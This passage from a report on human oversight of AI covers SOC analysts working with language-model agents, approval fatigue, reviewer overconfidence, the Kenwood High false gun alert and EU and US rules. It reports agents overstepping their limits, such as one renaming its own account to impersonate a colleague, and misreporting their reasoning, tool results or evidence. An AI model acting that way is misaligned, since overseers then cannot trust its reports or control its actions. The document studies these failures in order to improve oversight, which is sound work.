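A SOC could check for skill loss by testing analysts on old cases every few months with the AI switched off and comparing the results with their earlier scores. Using old cases rather than live ones means nobody has to give up the AI's help during a real attack. Interns who have used AI since their first day will have no earlier score and may never have learned the skill, so they need unassisted practice from the start. The exercise should record time as well as accuracy, because if analysts take twice as long without the AI, the SOC will need twice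 as many of them to get through the same queue during an outage.

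## Operators working with language models and agents

An alert alone leaves the investigation to the operator. A language model, which is software that generates text, can write the investigation report, with a verdict, reasons and a recommended response. An agent built on one can also look up the evidence and, if its permissions allow, carry out the response.

The operator then has to check an argument. For the 02:40 login, an agent might report that the employee has no trip booked and that the login came from an IP address with a bad reputation, then recommend that the analyst suspend the account. Either finding could be false, and even if both are true, they may not justify the suspension. Missing evidence is harder to notice than either problem. If the agent never searched the file-server logs, its report can still read well, and nothing on the screen shows that the search wasn't done.

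*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) describes a case at a university SOC. An alert warned that a request from an outside address to a web server might contain a disguised database command. The agent found that the traffic had matched the rule and that VirusTotal had detections on record. It called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the server and blocking the outside address. The analyst then told the agent to check the contents of the traffic, which turned out to be a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its filename. The agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

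To catch this error, the analyst had to notice which lookup was missing. Repeating the agent's lookups would not have helped, because they were correct. The agent's published instructions tell it to inspect the traffic and not to rely too heavily on VirusTotal, but an analyst can't assume that an agent follows its instructions.

### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 during live work between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. They volunteered for the trial and could use the model however they liked, as long as they didn't paste in confidential data.

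In about 31 per cent of the queries, analysts asked the model to explain, analyse or write a computer command, often with a question like "what does this do?". In another 22 per cent they asked it to write or improve text such as incident descriptions, and 11 per cent concerned code and search patterns. Three-quarters of the multi-step conversations had only two or three queries. The number of analysts using the model each month grew from four in May 2023 to 25 in February 2024, but use was very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were in the low-use group.

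CSIRO (2025), whose researchers worked on the study, reports that only 4 per cent of the analysts' requests, or about 120, asked for a direct answer such as "is this malicious?". CSIRO takes this as a sign that analysts preferred evidence and context to a ready-made decision.

That may be true, but the trial gave them little reason to ask for decisions. The model had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, so it could not have checked whether the employee in the 02:40 case was travelling. An analyst who understood this would ask it what a command did, then judge the alert without it. The 4 per cent also counts only what analysts asked for. Singh and colleagues found that the model's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour, inferred what the command was for, and recommended next steps, so an analyst could get something close to a verdict without requesting one.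 The researchers did not assess whether the answers were right.

GPT-4 is also far behind the models of 2026, and agents can now search a SOC's logs themselves. CSIRO announced a second phase that would use two years of data and analysts' accounts of their experience. That phase should help show whether analysts start asking for verdicts as they get used to the tool.

### Investigation agents in working SOCs

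Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou also timed their agent on eight real tickets. Each ticket was triaged twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and they alternated the order because knowing the case makes the second attempt easier. The paper reports a time saving of about 40 per cent, but the totals of the published times give 36 per cent. Averaging the times by order shows how much familiarity with the case affected them.

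| | By hand | With the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First attempt at a ticket | 15.9 minutes | 10.0 minutes |
| Second attempt at a ticket | 10.4 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

Already knowing the case saved researchers about as much time as using the agent. The agent's advantage is still 37 per cent when only first attempts are compared, but each cell averages only four tickets. The people who timed the attempts had also built the tool, and they did not score the verdicts. One ticket took longer with the agent because the researcher had to decode part of the traffic by hand. The agent saved the most time on tickets that needed searches across several systems.

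*Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, is the second paper from the same February 2026 workshop. It returns to the company whose analysts helped to build a query builder and other tools. A month after the researchers left, two of the three analysts they contacted said that the tools were still in use. One described using them when needed, to learn more about a case. This is encouraging, since research prototypes often fall out of use once the researchers leave, but three analysts are too few to establish much.

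Analysts there said that better queries gave them richer data and reduced the need to contact users, whose slow replies were a major cause of delay. This is useful, but in the 02:40 case a phone call to the employee is the only evidence that doesn't come from the logs, and an analyst with a persuasive report may not bother to make it. Some analysts also didn't know at first which data the tools could reach, which makes it hard to judge what an answer might have left out. In response, the researchers changed the interface and let analysts add their own material.

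### Vendors' results and practitioners' accounts

The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), a blog post by an industry association, reports the largest published test of an investigation agent. In the test, 148 people investigated two alerts, either manually or with a commercial agent sold by Dropzone AI. On an alert about publicly accessible cloud storage, 97 per cent of those using the agent correctly judged whether the case needed further action, compared with 68 per cent of those working manually. On an alert about failed logins, the figures were 85 and 63 per cent. Investigations with the agent were 45 per cent faster on one alert and 61 per cent faster on the other.

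These are large differences, and the post understates them slightly by calling the gain "22–29%" when it means percentage points. It does not say who paid for the study, and it ends by advising SOC leaders to adopt this kind of product. It also does not report how accurate Dropzone was alone or what participants did when it was wrong. If Dropzone was right about both alerts, anyone who copied its conclusions would have scored 100 per cent, and the test can't show whether participants would have caught a bad report.

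The post's main claim is about fatigue. The completeness of investigations fell from the first alert to the second by 29 per cent without Dropzone and by 16 per cent with it. But the two alerts were of different kinds, so the second may have been harder to investigate thoroughly. Two alerts are also very few for measuring fatigue.

Microsoft sells a rival, Security Copilot. Hahn and colleagues note that its system for guiding analysts' responses has shown strong triage performance in aggregate figures, but that these don't show how it affects individual analysts' work. Reddit posts give some evidence of how customers receive such products. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from three cyber security forums on the site, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Posters mentioned Security Copilot more than any other security-specific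 tool. In 20 posts, people described evaluating tools of this kind, including Security Copilot, but not adopting them, mainly because of poor performance and cost. One poster estimated that even minimal use of Security Copilot could cost as much as a full-time employee.

The researchers also sorted opinions by topic.

| Topic | Positive | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the tools can do | 174 | 97 |
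| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

Posters liked the speed of language models but distrusted their answers, and checking and correcting those answers can use up the time saved. One senior analyst reported that average triage time had dropped from about 45 minutes to under two, but did not let the tool take any action. Another poster, whose employer had replaced its older automation with a language model, said the team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. Others had seen a model invent evidence to support a wrong conclusion, which is a particular problem for people who have to check its reasoning.

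The uses people discussed also differed from those they had adopted. Triage and incident response came up in 43 per cent of the posts about uses, but in only 18 per cent of those about uses already in place, behind scripts and search queries (28 per cent) and reports (26 per cent). An analyst can test a script by running it, whereas a wrong triage verdict may go unnoticed for months. Only five posts described handing whole classes of routine cases to a model with minimal human involvement.

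Nobody can verify who these posters are, and people who discuss AI on Reddit are probably more enthusiastic about new technology than most analysts. The counts are therefore poor estimates of how many SOCs use language models, but the complaints about checking and reliability are specific enough to take seriously.

### One action, from request to review

When an agent can take actions as well as write text, the operator supervises a sequence of steps, each of which can fail in a different way.

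Supervision starts before the agent acts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that software developers revise plans with their agents, suggest solutions to them and configure them in advance. A SOC would do something similar by letting its agent read any log but requiring it to ask before suspending an account or disconnecting a machine.

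When the agent reaches one of those actions, it pauses and sends a permission request. Operators who receive many requests may stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites several sources for this problem, including an Anthropic post about a "safer way to skip permissions" in its coding agent, Claude Code. Users are also usually trying to get a job done, so refusing a request delays their own work.

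An operator can check an agent's request only if it includes enough information. A request that says only "Suspend this account?" leaves the operator with nothing to examine. A better request would include the exact command, the log entries behind it, what will stop working and how to undo it. The agent's own explanation is not a substitute for these details. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their reasoning, misreported what a tool had returned, or called a real tool with the wrong settings.

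The largest count of approval decisions comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) covers over 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed a third of the threats, and 7 per cent of players approved everything. About 35 per cent caught every threat, but some of them did it by blocking nearly everything. Only 21 per cent caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Even that standard is generous, since it would allow up to 40 needless interruptions on a day with 200 safe commands.

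Players did best with openly destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the machine, and missed 12 per cent of those. As Wauters points out, about a third of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew they were being tested. At work, harmful requests are rare, which would normally make people miss more of them. But a developer knows the project and isn't trying to score points under time pressure.

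After an operator approves a plan, the agent may not do what the operator had in mind. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers in the study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows the danger of this. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An operator who had approved the sensible plan "ask Alex, then copy the code" would never have seen the renaming, though they would probably have refused it if asked.

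Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents to find where each error began. In the median run, the error entered 18 per cent of the way through, long before its effect became visible. In 72 per cent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Someone who reviews a run afterwards by starting from the final answer, or from the step where the problem became visible, may therefore start too late in the log to see where the error began.

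The same analysis gives teams a reason not to assume they can always undo an agent's work. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A language model, Claude, read and labelled the runs, so people need to confirm the exact percentages. The sample also includes only failures, and successful runs might contain plenty of ignored warnings too.

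### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Reviewing finished work gives the overseer more time than approving single commands, but it has its own problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that explained the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect and passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

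They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39 per cent. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was hardly any higher when they had found the defect, so a manager could not have used it to choose which work to recheck.

Most participants were not idle. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
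| --- | --- |
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test.)

The biggest loss comes between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own code. In one task, which involved adding up a customer's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal that error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The analyst who told the university SOC's agent to look at the actual traffic was running the same kind of test, one that could have proved the agent wrong. Repeating a VirusTotal lookup could only confirm what it had already reported.

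The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose with programming skill, from 17 per cent for beginners to 39 per cent for intermediate programmers and 57 per cent for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't. Taking longer may well improve review, but part of the difference must be the time it takes to repair the code.

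After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had really performed. In the second round they fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent. Their checks exposed more defects and they recognised more of what they saw, though they didn't check more often. A visible failure also seemed to help, though perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result on visible failures as suggestive, since it rests on six people.

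Four of the six tasks contained a defect, far more than most real work would, and one participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant. The share of defects fixed also ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task, so 39 per cent is not a general rate for people who supervise agents. The finding that confidence is a poor indicator of whether someone has caught the error is more likely to hold elsewhere. It matches the result for the SOC analysts who felt sure of verdicts they explained badly.

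### The dispute over approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, doubts that repeated human approval can work. In an interview with The Register published on 20 June (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*), he said that people "are not terribly consistent". *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) includes longer extracts. Brandwine argued that people who have to approve an agent's actions over and over will do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who jump at every alarm on their first day and later stop responding.

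Amazon wants to rely mainly on other safeguards. Each agent has its own identity, so the log records which agent acted and on whose behalf. Its permissions are narrow, and automatic guardrails limit what it can do. The person who deployed it remains responsible for the results. Brandwine also reported that explaining to an agent why deleting a database would cause an outage worked much better than just forbidding the deletion.

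As Hembree notes, Amazon sells services for running agents, and customers will run fewer of them if a person has to approve every step. That doesn't make Brandwine's argument wrong, and it fits the research on rare targets and false alarms, but Brandwine offered an analogy and no measurements of people approving agents' actions. The decline isn't inevitable. Air traffic controllers kept responding to true alerts despite many false ones, and the programmers in the coding study improved after learning how they had done.

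The proposed safeguards also serve different purposes. Narrow permissions can prevent harm, but an agent permitted to disconnect laptops can still disconnect the wrong one. Identities and logs establish who is responsible afterwards, but they can't restore data if the agent has deleted the only copy.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that current approval doesn't work, but they blame the design of agents. They argue that developers build agents around what the software can do and leave users to keep up with long, fast-moving and scattered records of its activity. They call the result "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who rely on agents also lose some of the skill they need to judge them. They also raise a less familiar concern that if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work in training, tired overseers who approve anything fluent will teach the next version to be fluent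 and easy to skim.

The paper argues that developers and employers should treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Some of its remedies require more effort from the operator at important moments, such as recording a view before seeing the agent's or saying what evidence would change their mind. Others save effort, such as having the agent finish a whole unit of work and present all the changes together, while software checks anything that needs no judgement. Employers could arrange breaks, rotation and planted errors, and make sure that the person who approves an action doesn't gain from it. The paper acknowledges that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

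Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent requests authority to act, and that agents are changing too fast for people to settle into good habits. They also respond to the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, accepting that these are necessary but doubting that a tired operator will read them. Both replies are reasonable, but their position paper does not test its remedies on people who supervise agents. Some of the remedies have had mixed results elsewhere. For example, the physicians who judged heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer did not perform better as a result.

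Others defend human approval. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, Sarginson (2026) argues that securing agents requires human authorisation that others can verify. The case for human approval is strongest when an action can't be reversed, because logs and accountability then come too late. Mitchell and colleagues would also require explicit verification before an agent takes a consequential step. Even Brandwine told The Register that human approval is absolutely needed in some cases, but that nobody should expect it to work at high speed.

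The three positions are therefore closer than their titles suggest, and the practical question is how many requests should reach a person. Suppose an agent sends 200 requests a day and the operator can spend 17 minutes on them, or about five seconds each. If narrow permissions and automatic checks handle 196, the operator has more than four minutes for each of the other four, which is enough to open the logs or call the employee.

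Someone still has to choose the four correctly, and it isn't always obvious which actions are irreversible. Suspending an account looks drastic but takes a minute to undo. One of the threats in Wauters's game was a command that only displays a file of access keys, which looks harmless, but once an agent has sent those keys outside the organisation, nobody can get them back. A SOC that requires approval only for actions that look drastic would ask its analyst about the suspension and let the agent read the keys.

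## Authority to act and what the rules require

A reviewer can judge an alert correctly and still fail to stop the response it triggered. Operators therefore need authority over the response as well as good judgement. A gun alert at a school near Baltimore is the clearest recent example.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a ride home from football practice. One of them, aged 16, was eating Doritos. The school's cameras sent video to Omnilert software, which scans for objects that resemble firearms. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), issued with the county police, gives this timeline.

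| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues a gun alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

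The teenagers, who sued in November 2026, allege that officers drew their guns, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

The three reviewers correctly cancelled the alert within two minutes. Under the scoring that earlier sections suggest, the county would have recorded a wrong output that people corrected. But the reviewers' decision had no effect on what happened 11 minutes later, because the principal's call had bypassed them and gone from the school's officer to the precinct to a patrol car. The claim also changed as it was passed along. The software had estimated that an object in a boy's hand might be a gun, but the police set out to find a suspicious person with a weapon. An officer who hears the second version has little reason to ask whether the alert has been cancelled.

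Omnilert's own staff, who review alerts before schools receive them, had already failed to stop this one. The district budgeted $560,000 a year for that review service. The lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a firearm at 90 per cent.

Matthews reports that an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged. It also found that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same period, fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 needed a police response. The lawsuit calls more than 99 per cent of the alerts false positives. Matthews points out that some were for replica weapons or other objects worth a closer look, so the disagreement is again about whether benign triggers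 count as false positives. Either way, the software left most of the sorting of guns from other objects to the reviewers.

### How the principal missed the cancellation

The Baltimore Banner gives the fullest account of the inspector general's report. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the separate text announcing the cancellation. The principal reported noticing the cancellation text only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, and speaking to police officers, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

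Under the district's procedure, principals receive alerts "for awareness purposes" and take any concerns to the central safety office. That is a lot to expect of a principal who has just received a picture of what may be an armed person outside their school, so it would be safer to assume that anyone who gets such a picture may act on it.

Each extra recipient is also another person who might miss the cancellation. If each has a 2 per cent chance of overlooking it, the chance that at least one does is about 6 per cent with three recipients and about 26 per cent with 15. Most people who missed it would do nothing further, but the district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, so even an unlikely sequence of mistakes would happen eventually.

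The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and hold biannual training for school executives and police. Investigators couldn't verify that staff had attended the original training, because nobody supplied attendance logs. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and retrained all its administrators in November 2025. The police reminded school officers of the after-hours procedure.

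Retraining and reminders depend on people remembering a procedure while they are frightened. Fewer recipients and a common format are better remedies because they change what a principal sees, but neither helps once a report has reached the police. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the district loses control of alerts at that point. Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* proposes that the dispatch system log cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers know the call began with an AI alert. The organisation represents the students in a lawsuit, but its proposal addresses the stage at which the process failed.

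The inspector general also found no racial bias in the software, which looks for objects and doesn't consider a person's race. The student's grandfather disputes this. A detector can make more mistakes about one group even if race isn't an input, so settling the question requires comparing false-alarm rates between groups. The grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have called for help if the teenagers had been white, which no one could determine by testing the software.

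### What an override needs

An override is a person's rejection or reversal of what a system recommended or did. For it to work, one person or team has to be responsible for the decision. At Kenwood, three people had the authority to cancel the alert, but anyone with the picture could still start a police response. The responsible person or team also has to be easy to reach, since the principal did try to contact safety staff. Anyone should still be able to raise new evidence. A teacher who sees a gun should call the police at once and say that they saw it themselves, but someone who has only the software's picture should first ask whether the alert is still active.

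The cancellation must reach everyone who saw the alert, and preferably change the alert itself. A second text message leaves the first one looking as urgent as before. If the link had opened a page with "Cancelled at 7:06" across the image, the principal could still have seen the notice after zooming in. The students' lawyers allege that the principal forwarded a screenshot, which no later update can alter. Each image should therefore show when the camera took it and where to check the alert's status.

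An override also has to come in time. If a process will do harm in T minutes, a person can prevent the harm only when

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < T

There was enough time for review at Kenwood, where the first officer arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation. The analyst investigating the 02:40 login may have less time. If the thief needs ten minutes to copy the files and the analyst needs 15 to investigate, the review will finish too late. The software could block downloads from that account for half an hour while the analyst works, which would be a minor inconvenience to an innocent employee.

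That temporary block is a fallback, which is what happens when nobody has decided yet or the AI is unavailable. A safe fallback for a gun alert is much less clear. Armed officers endangered four teenagers at Kenwood, but waiting could be fatal if the gun is real. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, where it allegedly failed to detect the gunman's weapon before he fired. A reasonable compromise is to let officers start driving while a dispatcher calls the reviewers, and to tell the officers that the alert is unconfirmed.

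Finally, people must be able to stop a response without being punished for it. A reviewer who cancels an alert about a real gun can expect far more blame than one who forwards an image of a snack mistaken for a gun. Companies that monitor clients' networks face a similar imbalance, and their analysts forward nearly anything suspicious. An organisation can reduce the pressure by judging each cancellation on the evidence the reviewer had at the time. This protects reviewers from internal punishment for honest mistakes, but it probably would not protect them if a case went to a jury.

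### Stopping an AI system that runs machinery

For plants such as power stations and waterworks, CISA and its partner agencies treat AI systems that only give advice differently from those that exert control. Operators can put a recommendation, such as "service this pump on Tuesday", through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. When an AI system controls a physical process directly, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them, so the agencies advise organisations to limit AI control without a human in the loop.

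The guidance suggests three triggers for human intervention: a safety threshold, a conflicting reading from another sensor, or a change in the state of the process. For example, an AI system that adjusts the chlorine dose at a waterworks might make small changes on its own, but need an operator's approval for any dose above a set limit or whenever a second chlorine sensor disagrees with the first. The second sensor matters because an operator who sees only the data the AI used has no independent way to find out that the data are wrong. The guidance lists human senses among the alternative sources of data, along with vibration, temperature and voltage readings.

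The guidance also says that organisations should set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to a non-AI system, and have mechanisms that revert to conventional automation or manual control. Their incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Contracts with suppliers should state when AI features can be switched off, and give the operator control over this. Otherwise, a plant that has bought equipment with built-in AI could discover during an emergency that only the supplier can disable it.

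Manual control is a safe fallback only if staff can still operate the system by hand. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the skills they need during a failure. The waterworks could have each shift run the dosing by hand for an hour every month and time how long the changeover takes. If the changeover takes 12 minutes and the water would become unsafe in 8, the plant also needs an automatic fallback.

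The most restrictive advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The agencies consider them unreliable, partly because they tend to invent plausible but false information. The agencies place language models mainly in business networks, where these might work on data exported from the plant, and predictive models closer to the machinery. Language models have improved a great deal since the advice was issued in December 2025, but the randomness in their output is still a problem because a safety engineer needs to know what a system will do every time a pressure limit is reached. The agencies also call it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial plants.

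All of this is voluntary. The guidance creates no legal duties and includes no measurements of how well plants that follow it perform.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Some qualify because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Others qualify because of their use in areas listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and border control. The Act's introductory recitals exclude components used solely for cyber security from its definition of safety components in critical infrastructure. An ordinary SOC detector will therefore often fall outside the oversight rules.

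The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
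- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

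Remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face caught on camera, needs an extra check. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. An exception applies in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate. In these fields, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The rule also doesn't apply to systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

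A second check protects people against wrong matches but also causes more right ones to be rejected. Suppose each reviewer judges 15 per cent of matches wrongly and the two work independently. Both would confirm only about 2 per cent of the wrong matches, but also only about 72 per cent of the right ones. Separate review matters because reviewers who have seen each other's verdicts or the system's score will share more mistakes.

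None of these oversight duties applies yet. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, reports that EU institutions agreed in principle in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in July that the amendment had become law.

Also in May, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. As Arthur Cox summarises them, human involvement does not affect the classification, because it doesn't change a system's purpose or area of use. Oversight is a duty that comes with high-risk status, so the seller of a border-control tool can't escape the rules by adding an "Approve" button. The draft also treats connected systems, including agents that coordinate for a high-risk purpose, as one system, so a supplier could not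 avoid the rules by dividing a decision among several agents. The Commission could still revise the draft after consultation.

The Act itself also contains an exemption, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises. Under Article 6(3), a provider can assess its own Annex III system as posing no significant risk, and no authority has to review that assessment before the system is sold. One of the grounds covers systems "not meant to replace or influence" an earlier human assessment without proper human review. But people may defer to a tool whatever its provider intended. If the provider's assessment is wrong, the system is still exempt from Article 14, including its provision on automation bias.

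### What the US memorandum requires

The main American rules for civilian agencies come from the White House budget office. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses. These are uses where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. As in the European draft, a use can qualify with or without human oversight.

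The memorandum gave agencies a year to put the safeguards in place. Those that bear most directly on operators and affected people are:

- **Training.** Operators need periodic training and assessment specific to the system they use, so that they can interpret its output and manage its risks.
- **Oversight.** Human oversight, intervention and accountability must suit the use. Where practicable, the AI must also have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
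- **Review and appeal.** People affected by a decision must have access to a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal.
- **Feedback.** End users and the public must have a way to comment on the design, development and use of the AI, where appropriate, and agencies must use those comments in their decisions.

The last safeguard is the only one of these European and American provisions that addresses both ways of involving people. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover oversight of a working system, but don't require anyone to consult the future overseer about what the system should do. M-25-21 covers the design stage, but an agency could arguably comply by opening a comments inbox, which is about the weakest form of participation.

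Vought also recognises that waiting for approval can be dangerous, and that requiring it is impracticable when an automatic safety mechanism has to act at once to prevent harm. The agency must still work out who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it. This approach is right whenever a person can't respond in time.

The exemptions are broad. The memorandum doesn't cover AI used as a component of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work and military command. Vought refers agencies to separate policies for those systems. Intelligence agencies are encouraged to follow the minimum safeguards but are exempt from them. Small, temporary pilots are also exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must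 recertify the waiver every year, report it to the budget office and, as far as the law allows, publish a summary. Without an exemption or waiver, an agency that doesn't meet the minimum safeguards must safely stop using the AI.

Neither the Act nor the memorandum governed Kenwood, which involved a county school system in Maryland. Even if they had, their oversight provisions probably would not have prevented the police response. Three reviewers, one more than the Act requires for a biometric match, checked the alert and used their authority to override it. Better training might have stopped the principal from calling. But none of the provisions described here requires a cancellation to reach everyone who received the alert. They focus on the people who judge the output, and the failure at Kenwood happened after the reviewers had finished.

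### Oversight as an excuse for a bad system

In the 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make things worse by helping governments justify algorithms they otherwise couldn't defend. Green recommends that, before adopting a system, an agency show that using the algorithm is appropriate, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit its case for public review.

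Kenwood partly supports this. Hardly any school board would buy a detector that called the police by itself if more than 99 per cent of its calls were unnecessary. Human reviewers make the same detector acceptable, and pupils' safety then depends on everyone who handles an alert.

The reviewers' work also provides the best reply. They correctly stopped the Kenwood alert, and the inspector general's figures imply that people or procedures kept nearly all of the others from reaching the police. If the detector is used, it is much safer with reviewers than without them. Green questions whether it should be used at all. The American memorandum partly addresses this by requiring agencies to test a high-impact system, compare its expected benefits with their existing process, have someone who wasn't involved in development review the assessment, and stop using the system if they can't reduce its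 risks properly. Under the European draft guidelines, suppliers can't get a lower classification for a system by adding a human check. But neither set of rules clearly requires evidence, before launch, that the particular people who will oversee the system can catch its mistakes.

### Who takes the blame

Overseers can also protect the system from criticism. In the 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares them to the part of a car that absorbs a crash. When a complex system fails, blame falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed that a valve had been sent a signal to close. Operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open.

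Something similar began to happen after Kenwood. The Baltimore Banner reported in October 2025 that school officials and Omnilert both said the technology had worked as intended, while the district promised to retrain its staff. Their claim about the technology is accurate in a narrow sense, because the software is supposed to flag possible guns for review. But it also makes the principal seem the obvious person to blame, although the inspector general found that the way alerts appeared on a phone could contribute to the mistake.

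The principal did play a part in the outcome. The procedure was to contact the safety office, and 11 minutes passed between the cancellation and the call to the school's officer. Elish's argument is compatible with this, but it also requires asking who else could have prevented the outcome, including whoever designed the notifications, whoever decided that 15 people should receive them, and whoever let a precinct send armed officers without checking the alert's status. The lawsuit spreads responsibility in roughly this way, naming as defendants Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the suit accuses school officials of having "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". A court has yet to decide whether that is true.

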